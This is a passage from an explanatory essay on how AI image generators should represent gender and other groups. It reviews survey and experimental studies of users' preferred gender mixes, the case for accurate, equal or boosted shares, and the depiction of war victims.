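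This result may not carry over to AI images. The participants searched for each picture, chose it and uploaded it, which takes far more attention than seeing an illustration in an article. The experiment also compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones. Even a balanced set of pictures might make people think more about gender than text does, because a photograph of a doctor usually shows a gender that a sentence could leave out.

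Researchers could test whether AI images have lasting effects by showing people skewed or balanced pictures in a news feed for several weeks. A month later, they could ask the same people about the occupations in the pictures, in what looks like an unrelated survey. The effect could build up with repeated exposure, or people could forget each picture as soon as they scroll past it.

### Which mix users chose

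Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed a sample of 719 Americans representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated, for each of six categories of people, how many out of ten were women or men. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, helped hide the survey's purpose.

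The researchers then assigned each participant to one category, showed them 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people each, with anywhere from zero to ten women, and asked which mix they found appropriate. Of the six categories, only chief executive (CEO), firefighter and nurse are clearly occupations. The others were thief, terrorist and "kindergartner", which in American English usually means a child. Participants estimated that 21 percent of kindergartners were men, so most seem to have understood the word to mean a teacher.

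The table compares each person's choice with their own estimate. The "minority" is the less common sex in the category, and the last column covers people who thought the category was evenly split or were wrong about which sex was the majority.

| Category | Same as estimate | Equal shares | Minority shown as majority | Between estimate and equal | More skewed than estimate | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
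| CEO | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 3% |
| Nurse | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Kindergartner | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 5% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% | 4% |
| Thief | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% | 13% |
| Average | 26% | 5% | 12% | 24% | 27% | 6% |

Richter and colleagues conclude that users want pictures to match reality as they perceive it. The average choice was close to the average estimate in every category and differed significantly from an even split. This was true for women and men, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

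The researchers consider 26 percent a minimum for this preference because participants had answered 15 questions and might not have remembered their exact estimate. In about two-thirds of the cases in the fourth and fifth columns, the choice differed from the estimate by only one person in ten. If all of these participants were aiming for a match, about 60 percent of all participants wanted one.

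Some participants who chose a picture close to their own estimate of the sex ratio probably weren't trying to match it. A person who estimates that nine in ten firefighters are men and then chooses a picture with ten men is off by only one, but may want every firefighter to look typical. Of all participants, 14 percent chose a picture with only the more common sex although they knew the category was mixed. Such preferences can disappear in the averages, because choices that are more skewed than the estimates offset choices that are less skewed. For firefighters, the average choice did not differ significantly from the average estimate, although only a third of participants chose an exact match.

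The results for CEOs fit the conclusion least well. 64 percent of participants (the sum of the three columns for less skewed mixes) chose a picture with more female CEOs than they believed there were. Participants estimated that 20 percent of CEOs were women and on average preferred about 34 percent. Women run about 10 percent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. A generator that matched that statistic would show less than a third as many female CEOs as participants wanted on average.

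### A policy in words gets different answers

In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose a policy for image generators rather than a picture. Forty-four percent wanted images to show women and men in their real proportions, 32 percent wanted equal shares, and 4 percent wanted more women than in reality, to reduce inequality. Another 18 percent said it didn't matter, and only 1.3 percent wanted pictures that exaggerate existing gaps.

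Equal shares were about six times as popular when people chose a policy as when they chose among pictures in the study by Richter and colleagues. Hardly anyone chose exaggeration as a policy, yet 27 percent of participants in that study picked a mix more skewed than their own estimate. People may reject exaggeration in principle and still find an all-male fire crew the most natural picture. The studies also used different categories and questions, which may explain some of the gap.

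The pictures participants had just seen also influenced women's preferences, but not men's. Most women who had seen only objects preferred accurate shares, while women who had seen pictures with equal or reversed shares leaned toward equal shares.

### The case for each target

Generated images that match current statistics give users an accurate idea of who does a job, and outsiders can check the match against published figures. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a visual task made better judgements themselves, which offers some support for accuracy as a goal.

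The main objection to matching images to real-world proportions is that it can entrench a skew. If girls rarely see female engineers because there are few, and few become engineers because they rarely see any, accurate pictures help keep the number of female engineers low. This effect would be stronger than one would expect from the overall percentage, because users see pictures in small batches. If 10 percent of a generator's CEOs were women, a set of four pictures would show only men about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.656).

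Matching images to real proportions also requires choosing a country. Men are 44 percent of financial managers in the United States and about half in Britain, and the gap is much larger for many other jobs. The available statistics on thieves mostly describe the people police catch.

Equal shares avoid the need for such data and give neither sex a stronger claim to a job. They are also easy to apply to a category like "a person", where men and women are roughly equal in number. The best objection is that they can hide real inequality. A reader who sees boards of directors with five women and five men may conclude that the problem has been solved. In experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, people's estimates moved toward the pictures, which makes this a realistic concern. The evidence for a benefit is weaker, as equal shares did not reduce the association between men and brilliance in either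 study that tested them.

Supporters of deliberate over-representation compare it to affirmative action. They argue that showing many female engineers for a time could draw attention to discrimination and encourage girls to enter the field. It would also counteract the many skewed pictures elsewhere. But it imposes a social goal that the user did not choose, and someone would have to decide when to stop. Reversed pictures have a small, inconsistent effect, which is weak justification for imposing that goal on millions of users.

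This last objection is strongest when the provider hides its target, as Google did with Gemini, or prevents users from changing it. Richter and colleagues argue that designers who depart from users' expectations should state their value judgements openly.

A provider could also let users set the target. AlDahoul and colleagues trained 12 versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two sexes, and their software picks among them to match the shares the user chooses. When the target was equal shares, women rose from 5 to 50 percent of the doctors pictured. Most users would probably never change the setting, so the provider would still have to choose a default. It would also need an exception for historical prompts, where Gemini's tuning failed.

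### Why a survey can't decide what is fair

A survey of users leaves out many of the people the images affect. A woman who has never used an image generator may apply for an engineering job and be judged by someone who has seen thousands of generated pictures of engineers. Even if most users in some country wanted every doctor to be a man, their preference would not be a reason to call the pictures fair.

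Skewed images may also partly shape users' preferences. People want pictures to resemble reality as they perceive it, and pictures influence that perception. A generator that exaggerated the share of male managers could raise users' estimates of that share, and they might then prefer the exaggerated pictures. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't settle the ethical question and suggest studying whether people change their minds after considering the principles behind each option.

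Providers can still use surveys to learn which defaults will surprise people and need an explanation. But both of these surveys covered only Americans and only gender. Preferences could be quite different for ethnicity, or in countries where more or fewer women work.

### Victims of war

None of the three targets determines how an image generator should show the victims of a war. Matching the statistics could even produce sanitised pictures. If one in every hundred residents of a bombed city dies, a picture of ten residents chosen at random would show nobody dead about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904), leaving out the deaths that put the city in the news.

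Equal shares make little sense in images of war. For example, showing as many Russian as Ukrainian civilians among ruins would misrepresent the war in Ukraine. A provider that wanted to over-represent a neglected group would first have to decide whether that means male civilians, the elderly, the wounded, or victims of wars that get little coverage.

All three targets also cover only who appears in an image, not whether a wound should be visible, whether a grieving mother should face the camera, or whether a refugee should be rowing the boat or sitting in it. Survivors and victims' families have a stronger claim to be heard on those questions than a representative sample of users, and neither survey polled them.
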